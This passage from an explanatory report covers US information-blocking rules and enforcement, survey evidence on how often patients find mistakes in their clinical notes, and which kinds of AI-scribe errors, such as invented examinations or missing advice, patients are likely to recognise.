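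The rule requires access to the note, not accuracy. A clinic complies if it shows the woman her note as soon as her doctor signs it, even though the note wrongly lists chest pain, but it may break the law if it knowingly withholds an accurate note for two days without a good reason. To get the mistake corrected, she has to use a separate right under HIPAA to ask for an amendment.

### Penalties and enforcement

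The health department's Inspector General investigates claims of information blocking. Developers and networks can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending partly on how many patients the blocking affected and how long it lasted. The Inspector General's rule on these penalties, *Grants, Contracts, and Other Agreements*, came out in the Federal Register in July 2023, more than two years after the information-blocking rule took effect.

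Doctors and hospitals don't face these fines. If the Inspector General finds that a provider has blocked information, it refers the case to another agency, which can apply what the Cures Act calls "appropriate disincentives". The department set these out in a 2024 rule, mostly as lower Medicare payments.

Anyone can report suspected information blocking through ONC's website, and the law protects details that could identify the person who complained. From April 2021 to the end of August 2025, the office received 1,420 submissions and classed 1,336 of them as possible claims, or about 25 a month for the whole country, according to ASTP (2025), the name ONC used at the time. The claims are allegations, and their number is a poor measure of how often blocking happens. Patients have to know that the rule exists before they can complain, and a patient who has never seen a visit note online may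 not realise that one is missing.

Enforcement has become a higher priority since then. On 3 September 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the department to put more resources into it, according to HIPAA Journal's *HHS Announces Crackdown on Information Blocking in Healthcare* (2025). In June 2026 the head of ONC, Thomas Keane, promised to refer suspected blocking on the national record-exchange network to investigators, including the Inspector General and the Department of Justice, in a statement quoted in Mondaq's *TEFCA Expansion Signals Heightened Federal Scrutiny Of Health Information Sharing* (2026). By late October the Inspector General had investigations under way, and ONC had indicated that it was sending notices to developers whose software did not meet its requirements, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health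 IT Certification* (2026).

### What changed in late 2026

In December 2025, ONC proposed changes to both the information-blocking rule and its criteria for certified software. The final version, HTI-5, came out on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. It leaves the information-blocking regulations unchanged.

ONC had wanted to narrow some of the exceptions, including the one for infeasible requests. It had also proposed to make clear that "access" and "use" include those by automated systems, such as autonomous AI agents. This would have removed any doubt that the rule applies when a patient sends an AI assistant to fetch her notes. The existing rule still applies when automated tools are involved, and ONC could publish its next set of proposals before the end of the year, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking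 Rules Untouched* (2026). According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), ONC may issue the abandoned changes as a separate final rule, propose them again or include them in another of the department's rules.

HTI-5 does remove requirements on AI transparency. Certified software had to support "model cards", which let clinicians see how an AI tool worked and what data its developers had trained it on. Developers also had to manage the risks of tools that make predictions. The government justified dropping the cards by saying that few clinicians looked at them. The American Hospital Association told ONC that the information was critical to trust in AI tools and to patient safety, and the American College of Physicians warned that a lack of clarity could increase doctors' liability costs, HealthDay reported in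 May.

Patients who read AI-drafted notes probably lose little from this change. The cards were for clinicians and described tools that advise on care. It is doubtful that the requirement covered software that only drafts notes. While the cards were still mandatory, Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at the MedStar Health hospital group, told KFF Health News that no federal safeguard existed to vet scribe software.

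Two smaller changes could affect notes more directly. Developers no longer have to test the design of certain functions on users and report the results, and can instead attest that they have met the requirement. Ratwani worries that confusing record systems cause clinicians to make errors. From January 2027, certified software also no longer needs a function for recording health information that patients send electronically. ONC points out that developers can keep functions that are no longer required, and many may do so. But certification will no longer guarantee that a clinic's new system can record what patients send.

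### How many patients read their notes

Even before the rule took effect, more than 50 million patients in the United States could read their clinicians' notes, according to *Accessing open notes to improve patient safety and reduce disparities*, an article from the Betsy Lehman Center, the Massachusetts patient safety agency. That figure counts patients who had access, whether or not they read a note. To catch an error, a patient has to register for the portal, log in, find the note and read as far as the mistake. Someone who logs in for a blood test result may never open the note.

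Even a very large online survey of portal users can't show how many patients never look at their notes, because it reaches people who are already comfortable with the portal. The Betsy Lehman Center describes one from 2017 in which more than 23,000 patients at three health systems answered questions about their notes.

Blease, Salmi and colleagues report that by 2021, more than 4.5 million people in Sweden had opened their clinical notes online. That is about 45% of a population of about 10 million that includes children. The total counts everyone who had looked at least once since the service began in one region in 2012, so it includes people who read a single note years ago.

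The most important number for catching errors is the share of notes that patients open, which could be higher or lower than 45%. It would be higher if people with long-term illnesses, who have many visits, read most of their notes, and lower if many patients looked only once out of curiosity. We can't determine this share from the Swedish total or the American count of patients with access.

It is also hard to say how much note reading in the United States has increased since 2021. The rule gave access to patients whose providers had not previously shared notes, and it extended to all notes in October 2022. But the health systems that shared notes before the rule did so by choice, and some encouraged patients to read them. Patients elsewhere may have gained access without anyone telling them, so reading could have grown more slowly than access.

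### Sweden and England

Sweden reached its high figure differently from the United States. The Uppsala region gave adults online access in 2012, a national service followed in 2015, and every region had joined by the end of 2018. Swedish patients use one national portal, while American patients use each provider's own portal, so someone who sees doctors in three health systems may need three accounts to check all her notes.

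Swedish doctors resisted at first. Physicians in Uppsala reported the project to nine authorities, including the Work Environment Authority, to try to stop it. Many clinicians in both countries expected patients to become confused or anxious and take up more of their time. Blease, Salmi and colleagues argue that this attitude is a form of epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for treating people unfairly as sources of knowledge. On this view, a doctor who assumes that patients can't cope with their notes also misses what those patients know about their own illness.

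Some of the evidence for this argument is thin, such as comments from clinicians on Reddit and the medical news site Medscape. One nurse wrote that patients and families who read notes still had no idea what was going on. The authors accept that some patients are unreliable and that withholding notes is sometimes right. They object to treating patients in general this way, and for error checking that objection is fair, since a patient doesn't have to understand the whole note to see that it lists a drug she has never taken.

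England moved more slowly. In April 2020, the National Health Service announced that patients would be able to read their general practitioners' notes online, but only those written from then on. At that time, patients could use health portals to see their medications, test results, appointments and referral dates, but not most notes by hospital specialists. They could therefore have spotted a wrong drug on their medication list, but usually not a false symptom in a specialist's note.

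Open notes may also change what doctors write. In 2020, a physician writing in the medical journal *BMJ* worried that doctors would leave out unlikely diagnoses and concerns about how patients look after themselves, for fear of upsetting them. This would make AI omissions harder to recognise, because if the scribe drops a possible diagnosis, someone who notices the gap may assume that the doctor left it out on purpose.

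### Who reads less, and what families add

Patients who are older, have less education, are not white or have a first language other than English are less likely to look at their medical information online, according to the Betsy Lehman Center. From the start, people worried that open notes would mainly benefit patients with a device, a good internet connection and the skills to understand medical text.

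These gaps may matter more with AI scribes. British general practitioners named a second language and a complex medical history, which is more common in old age, among the sources of scribe errors. Some of the patients whose notes most need checking are therefore among the least likely to read them.

Patients who do read their notes seem to benefit a good deal. At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, 75% of patients who preferred a language other than English said open notes helped them understand their prescriptions, compared with 64% of English speakers. Among patients with no more than a high school education, 36% said the notes helped them follow through on recommended tests, compared with 21% of those with advanced degrees. These are patients' own opinions from one medical centre, and they don't show whether people who never log in would benefit as much. They do suggest that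 lack of interest is not the only reason for low use in these groups.

The researchers suggest that these patients benefit because they can take the note home and share it with friends and relatives who help them translate and understand it. These helpers may also catch errors. A son who translates a note for his mother may notice the wrong dose of a medicine he collects for her every month, but he is less likely to notice a missing symptom if he wasn't at the appointment.

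Family members can also have formal access to the record, often called proxy access. The information-blocking rule covers legal representatives, such as someone with authority to make health care decisions for the patient. A provider can refuse a representative's request when a clinician judges that access would put the patient or someone else at risk and the other conditions of the rule's harm exception are met. Proxy access is more complicated for teenagers, who may want to keep some matters from their parents, and for people with advanced dementia, who may be unable to say who they want to read their notes.

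For a patient with dementia, a relative may be the only person outside the clinic who can check the note. A daughter who attends her father's appointments has heard the conversation the note is based on. A third voice in the room may make a scribe error more likely, but it also means someone besides the doctor may remember what was said.

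## The mistakes patients report in their notes

About one in five patients who read their notes online say they have found a mistake in them, according to *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020), the first large survey to ask patients about mistakes in outpatient notes. The survey was done in 2017, before AI scribes came into general use, so the mistakes were in notes that clinicians had typed, dictated or pasted together from earlier ones. The share ranges from 12% to 51% in later, smaller surveys, largely because the researchers asked different people different questions.

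### The 2017 survey

Between June and October 2017, Bell and colleagues invited 136,815 patients of the three health systems that had hosted the original open notes trial to take a survey. All were adults who had at least one outpatient note and had logged in to their portal in the past year. A total of 29,656 (21.7%) responded. The analysis covers the 22,889 who answered the questions about mistakes and had read at least one note in the previous twelve months, according to both their own answer and the portal's log.

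The researchers asked these readers whether they had ever found anything in their visit notes they thought was a mistake, leaving aside misspellings and typing errors. Of the 22,889 readers, 4,830 (21.1%) said yes, 15,069 (65.8%) said no and 2,990 (13.1%) didn't know. Of those who said yes, 1,563 rated the most serious mistake they had found as somewhat serious and 480 rated it as very serious, together 42.3%. About 9% of all readers had therefore found a mistake they considered somewhat or very serious, and about 2% had found one they considered very serious.

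### What the 21% measures

The 21% is the share of patients who reported a mistake in any of the notes they had ever read. Nearly three quarters of all the patients had been reading notes for at least a year, and half had read four or more in the past twelve months.

The 21% is a share of patients, so it doesn't show how many notes contain a mistake. If every patient had read two notes, and each note had the same chance of containing something its reader took for a mistake, a chance of about 11% per note would produce the 21%. If every patient had read twenty notes, a chance of just over 1% would produce it. Bell and colleagues grouped together everyone with four or more notes in the past year, so their data don't settle which rate is closer to the truth.

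Perhaps one note in ten looks wrong to a new reader, judging by two of the smaller groups. Among patients who had read only one note in the past year, 9.9% had found a mistake at some time, and among the 514 who had started reading notes within the past week, 13.4% already had. Some of these patients may have opened their notes because they suspected a mistake. If every note had the same one-in-ten chance of looking wrong, about a third of patients who had read four notes would have found a mistake. Only 27% of those who had read four or more had found one, so mistakes may cluster in certain patients' notes, or certain readers may rarely notice them.

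The 21% is also not the share of errors that patients catch. Suppose 100 patients read their notes and 21 report a mistake. If all 100 sets of notes contain an error, the patients have caught about a fifth of them, but if only 21 sets do, they may have caught every one. Telling these cases apart would require an independent search of the notes for errors, which Bell and colleagues did not do.

People easily mistake the figure for the chance that a given record contains an error. In November 2025, researchers at the University of Texas at Dallas began a trial of messages that encourage people to check their records. One message warns of "a 20% risk of having an error in your EHR" (electronic health record), according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on the website Syfrah (2025). The entry gives no source for the 20%, but a survey of readers could not establish that risk. Bell and colleagues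 cite research suggesting that at least half of electronic records may contain an error. A patient who believes the message might be too confident that her own record is correct.

Bell and colleagues make a similar mistake when they compare their 21% with a 7% error rate in notes made by speech recognition, and infer that patients can detect more than transcription mistakes. The 21% is a share of people, while the 7% is a rate of errors in documents. Their conclusion is right, but the evidence for it is the patients' own descriptions of what they found.

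### What patients found wrong

At two of the three health systems, the researchers asked patients who had found a serious mistake to describe it in their own words. They then tried to classify the 433 descriptions from patients who had called the mistake very serious, but 77 were too vague. A description could fall into more than one category, so the percentages for the remaining 356 add up to more than 100.

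Diagnostic errors made up the largest category, at 27.5%. One patient had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early breast cancer that has not spread, but the note recorded it as "disseminated cancer", and another physician sent condolences. Another patient carried an inherited BRCA1 variant that raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer but was recorded as not having it. The clinician was surprised and corrected the note immediately.

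Mistakes in medical history came next, at 23.9%, and included many symptoms that patients had described but the clinician had recorded as absent. A pianist who had made the appointment for hand pain found that the note recorded none. Other patients read about operations they had never had, such as a hysterectomy or gallbladder removal.

Mistakes about medications or allergies accounted for 14.0%. One patient noticed a tenfold dosing error in a note that another physician was using for an infusion. Another found before an operation that the record was missing an allergy that had once caused anaphylaxis, a severe reaction that can kill.

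Mistakes about tests and procedures made up 8.4%, and some of the patients who reported them had compared one document with another. In one case, a pathology summary listed two lymph nodes with cancer, while the detailed report listed three. The physician had read only the summary. According to the patient, the third node changed the stage of the cancer and the treatment options. Anyone with both documents, including the physician, could have found this mistake without remembering the consultation.

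In 6.7% of the descriptions, patients complained about the record of the physical examination, including parts they said had not taken place. Another 6.7% concerned conversations that the patient said had never happened, such as a discussion of the risks of an injection. These complaints closely resemble the fabrications in AI drafts, but they come from many clinicians' older practice of starting from a template that already contains a full examination or a standard statement about counselling. The text stays in the note unless the clinician deletes it.

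In 6.5% of the descriptions, the patient had found information about someone else. One transplant centre had mixed up the records of two patients with the same name. A further 3.4% involved the wrong side of the body, including the wrong eye for an upcoming operation. More rarely, patients complained about old labels that later doctors kept believing. One patient had been sober for six years, but each new doctor took a mention of social drinking in the record as current.

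Bell and colleagues didn't give omissions a separate category. Missing information was among the most common complaints in the "other" group, which made up 14.9% of the descriptions, but omissions also appear under medical history and allergies. We therefore can't tell from this survey how many of the very serious mistakes were omissions. We also don't know what the less serious mistakes were, because the researchers analysed only descriptions of very serious ones, which came from about a tenth of the patients who had found a mistake.

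The researchers classified 58.9% of the 433 descriptions as including something that could affect a diagnosis. This figure is generous because it includes every mistake in several broad categories, such as medical history and family history, whether or not a diagnosis was in doubt.

### Who finds mistakes

Some patients were much more likely than others to find a mistake. The table shows the share of each group that had found any mistake and the group's relative risk of finding a serious one. The relative risk is how many times as likely the group was to report a serious mistake as the comparison group (marked 1), after adjusting for the other characteristics in the table and for sex, race, ethnicity, language and how long the patient had been reading notes.

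| Group | Found any mistake | Relative risk of finding a serious mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Notes read in the past year** | | |
| 1 | 9.9% | 1 |
| 2 or 3 | 16.1% | 1.82 |
| 4 or more | 27.0% | 3.09 |
| **Age** | | |
| 18–24 | 11.2% | 1 |
| 25–44 | 17.9% | 1.81 |
| 45–64 | 22.3% | 2.23 |
| 65 or older | 22.8% | 2.00 |
| **General health** | | |
| Good, very good or excellent | 19.9% | 1 |
| Fair or poor | 27.7% | 1.89 |
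| **Education** | | |
| High school or less | 12.0% | 0.57 |
| Some college or technical school | 17.6% | 0.81 |
| Four-year degree or some graduate school | 20.2% | 1 |
| Master's or doctoral degree | 25.6% | 1.38 |

The first rows are unsurprising, since patients who read more notes have more chances to find a mistake. The results for age and health are encouraging because older and sicker patients have the most to lose from a wrong record. Their notes may contain more errors because there is more to get wrong, or these patients may read more carefully because more depends on the record. The survey can't separate these explanations. Adjusting for the number of notes doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a patient with forty notes in a year counts the same as one with four.

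Patients with doctorates were twice as likely to report a mistake in their notes as those who left school at 18, probably because the less educated patients overlooked mistakes or didn't feel sure enough to call something wrong. People who work in health care were also more likely to have found a mistake (30.9%, compared with 19.4% of everyone else), which fits this explanation.

Patients who mainly spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were 40% less likely than English speakers to report a serious mistake. Only 75 readers spoke mainly Spanish at home, too few to show whether they differed from English speakers. Patients whose first language is not English are also less likely to open their notes, which further reduces the checking their notes get. Asian patients were 37% less likely than white patients to report a serious mistake, while Black and white patients showed no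 clear difference.

Women were 1.79 times as likely as men to report a serious mistake. The reason is unclear from the survey. Women's notes may contain more serious mistakes, women may be more likely to spot them when reading, or both.

### Other surveys, other questions

In a January 2019 poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, 21% of respondents said they or a family member had noticed an error in their electronic record (Muñana, Kirzinger and Brodie, *Data Note*, 2019). The poll surveyed nearly 1,200 US adults, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Patients Give Positive EHR Feedback, Though Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2019). Bell and colleagues find the match with their own 21% reassuring, but the two figures measure different things. KFF counted errors noticed by relatives, which raises its figure, and included people who had never looked at a note, which lowers it. Its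 figure also covers the whole record, not just the notes. The most common complaint was an incorrect medical history (9%), followed by errors in personal information (5%).

For seven months in 2017, researchers asked users of a patient portal in north-west London whether they had noticed any errors in their record that day. In *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, Freise, Neves and colleagues (2021) report that 26 of the 210 responses (12.4%) were yes. People could respond each time they logged in, so this is closer to a rate per login than a rate per patient. Only 160 responses were definitely from first-time respondents. Most of the errors were outside visit notes. Users described wrong addresses, missing appointments, a scan under the wrong name and a blood glucose result that seemed to belong to someone else. *Patients' Willingness and Ability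 to Identify and Respond to Errors*, a later study involving the same portal, found that 79 of 445 patients (17.8%) had noticed errors in their records, many of them again about appointments.

Far fewer patients report something when researchers simply give them a way to do so and wait. HealthDay (2019) describes a pilot at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, one of the hospitals in Bell's survey, where obstetrics and gynaecology patients could send feedback on their notes. Of 9,550 patients, 6,594 read at least one note, and 212 of those readers (about 3%) sent 232 reports. Many of the reports contained no complaint, as 92% of patients felt that the notes described their visit accurately and 56% added praise or thanks. The inaccuracies patients found were most often in the description of symptoms (29%), followed by family history (21%). The 3% is much lower than Bell's 21% partly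 because patients can notice a mistake without telling the clinic about it.

Apart from KFF's, these figures come from people who had chosen to log in to a portal. For *Patients' perceptions of their doctors' notes and after‐visit summaries* (2017), Belyeu, Klein and colleagues gave 27 patients with poorly controlled diabetes a printed copy of their latest note. Only ten of the patients had ever used the portal. They attended two Seattle clinics for people with little money or insurance. Eleven were Black, and ten had no more than a high school education. After reading the note, 19% said it was not accurate. Most of the errors were in sections that the record system fills in automatically or from a template, above all the lists of medications and health problems. One patient estimated that 90% of the drugs on the list were years out of date.

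Everyone in this study read one note, so its 19% is the only figure here for the share of patients who report a mistake in a single note. The estimate is rough, since even with a random sample of 27 the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 38%. This sample was not random, because clinic staff had picked patients who were likely to take an active part in a discussion. Still, these patients had little experience of reading notes, and several recognised mistakes as soon as they were given a note to read.

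### Why the Nordic figures are higher

The highest shares of patients reporting errors come from Sweden. In *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, Bärkås, Kharko and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,334 responses to a survey run in the national portal over three weeks in early 2022. Of the 3,131 respondents who had received mental health care in the previous two years, 50.7% reported finding an error in their record, compared with 36.0% of the other 9,203.

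The researchers asked about omissions separately, and 34.8% of the mental health patients and 26.4% of the others had found something missing. Respondents could therefore report a missing symptom even if they didn't consider an omission a mistake. Bell and colleagues asked a single question, and some patients may have answered no because everything in the note was true.

The Swedish survey's figures are high partly because it asked about the whole record, which for most respondents contained notes from many visits. It also reached people who were already using the record service, so many respondents were frequent readers. Of the mental health patients, 45.5% had opened their record more than 20 times in the past year, as had 32.9% of the others. Among Bell's respondents, frequent readers found the most mistakes, and the same is probably true in Sweden.

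The gap between the two Swedish groups is harder to interpret. Mental health patients were younger and more often women, so Bärkås and colleagues compared 2,915 of them with the same number of other patients, matched by age and gender. The gap barely changed (50.5% against 36.6%). But the researchers did not match the groups on health or on how often they read their records. The mental health patients were in worse health and read their records more often, which could explain some of the gap. The researchers also suggest that psychiatric conditions are harder to describe objectively, which leaves more room for patient and clinician to disagree. Among mental health patients, 37.8% had felt offended by something in their record, compared with 17.6% of the others, and it can be hard to separate an offensive sentence from an incorrect one.

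Norway shows the same pattern. In *Users' Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records*, 48.6% of mental health patients and 26.7% of patients receiving other care had found mistakes. *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records* compares mental health patients in four countries. In Finland, Norway and Sweden, 46% to 51% had found errors, compared with 21% in Estonia. The Estonian group was small (334 people), and the figures don't show whether its records were better or its patients less critical.

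The wording of the question can affect how many patients report mistakes as much as the country does. In 2021, Kujala, Hörhammer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,135 users of Finland's national portal for *Patients' Experiences of Web-Based Access to Electronic Health Records in Finland*. They invited people to describe any difficulties with reading notes, without asking directly about mistakes, and 80 of them (2.6%) mentioned incorrect information, including one who had read about a cancer they did not have. Far more complained about medical terminology. The Finnish mental health patients in the four-country comparison were a different group, but the gap between 3% and 46% is too wide for that to be the only reason. Many people who have seen a mistake don't mention it unless asked.

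### American surveys since 2021

A search found no US survey that has repeated Bell's question since the information-blocking rule took effect. The closest is a poll of more than 1,000 American consumers, in which 45% said they had found inaccuracies in their medical records. Wicklund reports it in an undated article, *Patients Are Finding Errors in Their Medical Records*. A polling firm conducted the poll for Carta Healthcare, a technology company whose co-founder presented the results as a sign of AI's promise in managing health records.

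The 45% is therefore weak evidence that patients now find more mistakes. In the same poll, 86% believed that their records were accurate, so many respondents must have regarded the mistakes as minor or already corrected. Mistakes in personal information were the most common (33%), ahead of mistakes about allergies (23%). The age pattern is also the reverse of Bell's. About 61% of the youngest adults had needed to correct a mistake, compared with 32.5% of the older generations. We don't know whether Bell's 21% still holds now that nearly all American patients have access to their notes, or whether it would differ for notes that began as AI drafts.

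### Whether a perceived error is an error

Bell and colleagues did not check the mistakes patients reported against the patients' records, but some are almost certainly real. A left-right mix-up or a number that differs between two reports is easy to confirm. In the BRCA1 case, the patient said the clinician confirmed the mistake at once.

Other reports are disagreements. Between 2015 and 2021, patients in the Swedish region of Uppsala could comment on their notes and choose to let clinicians see the comments. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* (Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund, 2026) analysed 1,655 of these comments and found that 590 (35.7%) concerned perceived inaccuracies, which included factual errors, missing information and disagreement with what the clinician had written. One patient pointed out that the problem was in the left foot, not the right. Another,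 citing side effects, denied having agreed to start a drug, a dispute that a recording of the visit might settle. A third was upset at being described as indecisive and unrealistic about their condition. That is the clinician's opinion, and a recording would not show whether it was right.

Hagström and colleagues could not see the notes that the comments referred to, so they could not tell errors from disagreements. If clinicians had written the same notes with an AI scribe, patients could have made all three comments in the same words, and only the first would clearly point to a fault in the text.

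Patients' memories are unreliable too. Finnish respondents mentioned help with remembering more often than any other benefit of notes, and many explained that they had felt tense or overwhelmed during the appointment. Someone who reads a note because she has forgotten part of the visit may also have forgotten a question the doctor asked. One of Bell's respondents complained that a cardiologist kept writing that the patient "denied" symptoms nobody had asked about. The cardiologist may have left a standard sentence in the note, or the patient may have forgotten a quick run of questions.

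Some independent evidence supports the patients' reports. Bell and colleagues cite a study in which people trained to act as patients visited physicians unannounced, and researchers compared the physicians' notes with audio recordings of the visits. The notes included some findings that were not part of the visit, a problem many patients in the survey had also complained about. In the Boston pilot, clinicians who reviewed the reported mistakes judged that 75% could affect care, but that judgment does not establish whether the patients were right.

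Survey respondents were not typical either. Four in five were white, 68% had at least a four-year degree, and 14% worked in health care. White and highly educated patients were among the most likely to find mistakes, so a more representative group would probably have reported fewer. Patients who had found a mistake may also have been more likely to respond. If none of the roughly 114,000 people left out of the analysis had found one, the share among everyone invited would be 3.5%. That is unrealistically low, but it shows how much the result depends on the people who did not respond.

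### Mistakes that readers miss

Missed errors are harder to measure, because patients can't report errors they haven't noticed. In Bell's survey, 80.5% of readers felt confident or very confident that they could find mistakes in their notes, but nobody tested whether they could. A confident reader who reports no mistakes may have an accurate note or may have missed something.

Medical language is one obstacle to spotting errors. In the London survey, 27% of responses described at least some difficulty understanding the record, and users most often blamed terminology and test results. Some didn't know how worried to be about a result outside the normal range, so they would have been unlikely to notice an incorrect one. In Seattle, 29% of the patients with diabetes thought their note contained too much jargon. One of them couldn't understand three quarters of it and saw no reason to try.

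Patients may also notice a mistake but not consider it serious. Bell and colleagues warn that some of these mistakes could have important consequences for patients' health. Someone who sees an old blood thinner on her medication list may dismiss it as untidy record-keeping because she knows she stopped taking it, but an emergency doctor who reads the same list may delay an operation because of it.

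## Which AI errors a patient can recognise

A patient can recognise an error in her note only if she knows the truth, the error is visible in the text, and she understands the line it is in. The woman whose note wrongly lists chest pain meets all three conditions, because she knows her chest didn't hurt, the symptom is on her screen, and the words are ordinary English. Many other errors fail at least one condition. The answers in the table are judgements based on the nature of each error, because a search found no study that measured how often patients spot each kind.

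| Error in the note | Does the patient know the truth? | Is the error visible? | Can a lay reader understand the line? | Chance of recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented drug use | Yes | Yes | Usually | High |
| Examination never done | Usually | Yes | Often not, if the findings are in abbreviations | Moderate |
| Consent never given | Usually | Yes, but standard wording is easy to skip | Yes | Moderate |
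| Wrong dose | Yes for a medicine she already takes, often not for a new one | Yes | Sometimes | High for an old medicine, low for a new one |
| Missing allergy | Yes | No, unless the note states that she has none | There is no line to read | Moderate |
| Missing counselling | Only if she remembers the advice | No | There is no line to read | Low |
| Wrong clinical inference | Rarely, though she may know the facts behind it | Yes | Often not | Low |

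### Facts about the patient's own life

Patients are most reliable on facts they knew before the appointment. AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’* reports doctors' accounts from a webinar held by Avant, an Australian organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes. In one, a scribe recorded an oral contraceptive prescription for a male patient, who could recognise the mistake without remembering the consultation. Whitaker (2025) describes a similar fault in *Doctors, beware the AI scribe*. He is a British doctor who moved to Canada, and his patients like to ask about the move. He lost count of how many of them the software recorded as having recently moved from the UK.

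Invented drug use is also easy to recognise. Someone who has never taken an illegal drug knows that for certain, and notes usually describe drug use in plain words, although a patient might not understand an abbreviation such as IVDU (intravenous drug use).

Wrong dates are harder to recognise, because they may be nearly right. MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* (2026) gives the example of a patient who says her symptoms began "around Christmas" and finds an exact date in the note. She may not object if that date is only a week out. The article is about a physician assistant on medical leave with a serious illness, who wrote on Reddit that AI-drafted notes of their own visits contained wrong onset dates and listed new problems as chronic. "Chronic" means long-lasting in medicine, but many people take it to mean severe, so a lay reader who felt very ill might have accepted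 the word. The physician assistant had the training to see what it implied. Nobody has checked the account against the records.

A patient can recognise a wrong dose more easily if she already takes the medicine, because she can compare the note with the box. With a new prescription, she may have heard the dose only once, and the pharmacy label is her best check. The label may reveal the mistake if the doctor entered the prescription separately, but if the same wrong dose went into the note and the prescription, the label will match the note and she will have no reason to question either. Many people also can't read some of the units and abbreviations used for doses, such as "bd" for twice a day.

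A patient knows her allergies as well as she knows whether she uses drugs, but a missing allergy is harder to notice than invented drug use because there is no false statement for her to see. If the note has no allergy section, nothing prompts her to notice the omission. Many notes do have one, though, and she has a good chance of noticing the error if the software leaves it empty or fills it with "no known drug allergies".

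### What happened during the visit

Other errors concern the consultation itself, which the patient has to check from memory. Doctors at the Avant webinar also reported a scribe that made up a whole neurological examination, and Whitaker has caught his scribe recording findings from examinations he had not performed. A patient usually knows whether a doctor tapped her knees or shone a light in her eyes, but she also has to realise that the note describes an examination. Few lay readers would recognise "CN II–XII intact, power 5/5" as normal results from tests of muscle strength and the nerves of the head and face.

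Patients can also be wrong about examinations. Doctors record things they notice without a formal test, such as how a patient walks into the room or whether she is short of breath as she talks. She may report such a line as invented because nobody formally examined her, even though the doctor did observe it.

A statement that the patient consented to recording is easier to understand, but it is easy to overlook among the standard statements. She may also be unsure whether it is true, since she may have agreed in a form she signed at the desk. The recording won't always settle the matter. Gordon, for example, asks for permission before she starts the app, so if a scribe noted a patient's consent, the statement would be true but nothing in the transcript would support it.

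Whitaker's scribe has also recorded advice he never gave. A patient can usually see and understand such a line, but she may not trust her memory enough to object. If the note describes a talk about a new drug's side effects that never took place, she might find it plausible and assume she had forgotten it. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a similar risk for tired or inexperienced clinicians, who may conclude that the AI is right and their own memory wrong, a tendency called automation bias. Patients are probably prone to it too.

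Missing counselling is even harder to recognise. A patient who was told to come back if a rash spread will notice that the scribe left out the warning only if she remembers it. Patients who use their notes as a reminder are in the worst position, because the note won't contain the instruction they forgot.

### Medical judgements

A patient often can't check a diagnosis or an explanation for a symptom against her own knowledge, because she went to the doctor to find out what was wrong. The wording may also be unfamiliar, and a wrong diagnosis can look as convincing to her as a right one.

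A patient has a better chance of recognising an error if the note gives her a diagnosis she would already know about if it were true. ynet's *הרופאה נתנה ל-AI לסכם את הביקור*, a Hebrew article about AI scribes in Australia, mentions a patient whose record wrongly included epilepsy, and a woman with breast cancer whose record named the wrong breast. Someone who has never had a seizure or taken epilepsy medicine has good reason to question the first error, and questioning the second takes no medical training. If the software had named the wrong type of tumour, the woman could have found the mistake only by comparing the note with the pathology report.

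Patients can also recognise a wrong inference when they know the facts behind it. If a doctor's note attributes a patient's tiredness to night shifts, and she works in the daytime, she knows the explanation is wrong even if she does not know the right one. If the explanation rests on a blood result, she has to trust it or ask.

Patients also reject correct judgements, like Gordon's patient who did not believe he had cancer. A patient's objection to a diagnosis is therefore weaker evidence of an error than her objection to a note that lists a drug she has never taken.

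### Recognition, recall and how much patients remember

Patients, like doctors who review a draft, find it easier to spot a false statement than to notice a missing one. A woman who reads "allergic to penicillin" only has to decide whether it is true, but to notice that the AI scribe left out an instruction, she has to remember it unprompted. She has only one appointment to remember, but she may have been anxious, in pain or trying to follow unfamiliar terms.

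Patients immediately forget 40% to 80% of what health professionals tell them, and almost half of what they remember is wrong, according to the review *Patients' memory for medical information* (Kessels, 2003). Even at 40%, many patients would be unable to list everything the doctor advised.

In *Factors associated with patient recall of key information in ambulatory specialty care visits*, Laws, Lee and colleagues (2018) recorded visits to specialists and later asked the patients about the decisions and recommendations made there. Patients accurately recalled 49% of these without a prompt and another 36% with one. They remembered the remaining 15% wrongly or not at all. Patients who had not finished high school recalled 38% unprompted, compared with 65% for those with a college degree.

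If these results carry over to reading notes, a patient could notice a missing recommendation at most about half the time, and probably less often, because she would have to both remember it and see that it was absent. The gap by education suggests that less educated patients would miss more omissions, even if they opened their notes just as often. When the recommendation is in the note but wrong, reading it would prompt her memory, so her chance of catching the mistake should be higher.

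The comparison has limits, because Laws and colleagues tested memory for things doctors did say. To reject a fabrication, a patient must be sure that something did *not* happen, which may be harder when the false sentence is as ordinary as a warning about side effects. Their results also concern what doctors told patients, while many scribe errors concern what patients told doctors. A patient can know that she has never had chest pain even after forgetting whether the doctor asked about it.

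Whitaker's experience fits the difference between recognition and recall. He caught invented examinations, advice and moves from the UK, but had not noticed his scribe leaving out anything crucial. His scribe may rarely omit important things, or he may have missed some omissions, since a doctor reviewing a draft would notice false lines more easily than missing ones.

A patient can make some omissions easier to notice by writing down her symptoms, allergies and the doctor's instructions before she opens the note. She can then look for each item instead of trying to think of what is missing. The list would help only with what she remembered to include.

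### Cases in which patients found errors

Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on a representative poll and 44 stories that people chose to send in. Healthwatch did the research because patients had told their local Healthwatch that AI scribes were causing errors in their records. In one story, a patient who works in health care noticed a misdiagnosis in an AI-generated summary and told the service, which eventually corrected it and called it a typo. The patient found the experience very traumatising. The correction supports the account, but Healthwatch published the story anonymously, without the underlying record or the name of the diagnosis.

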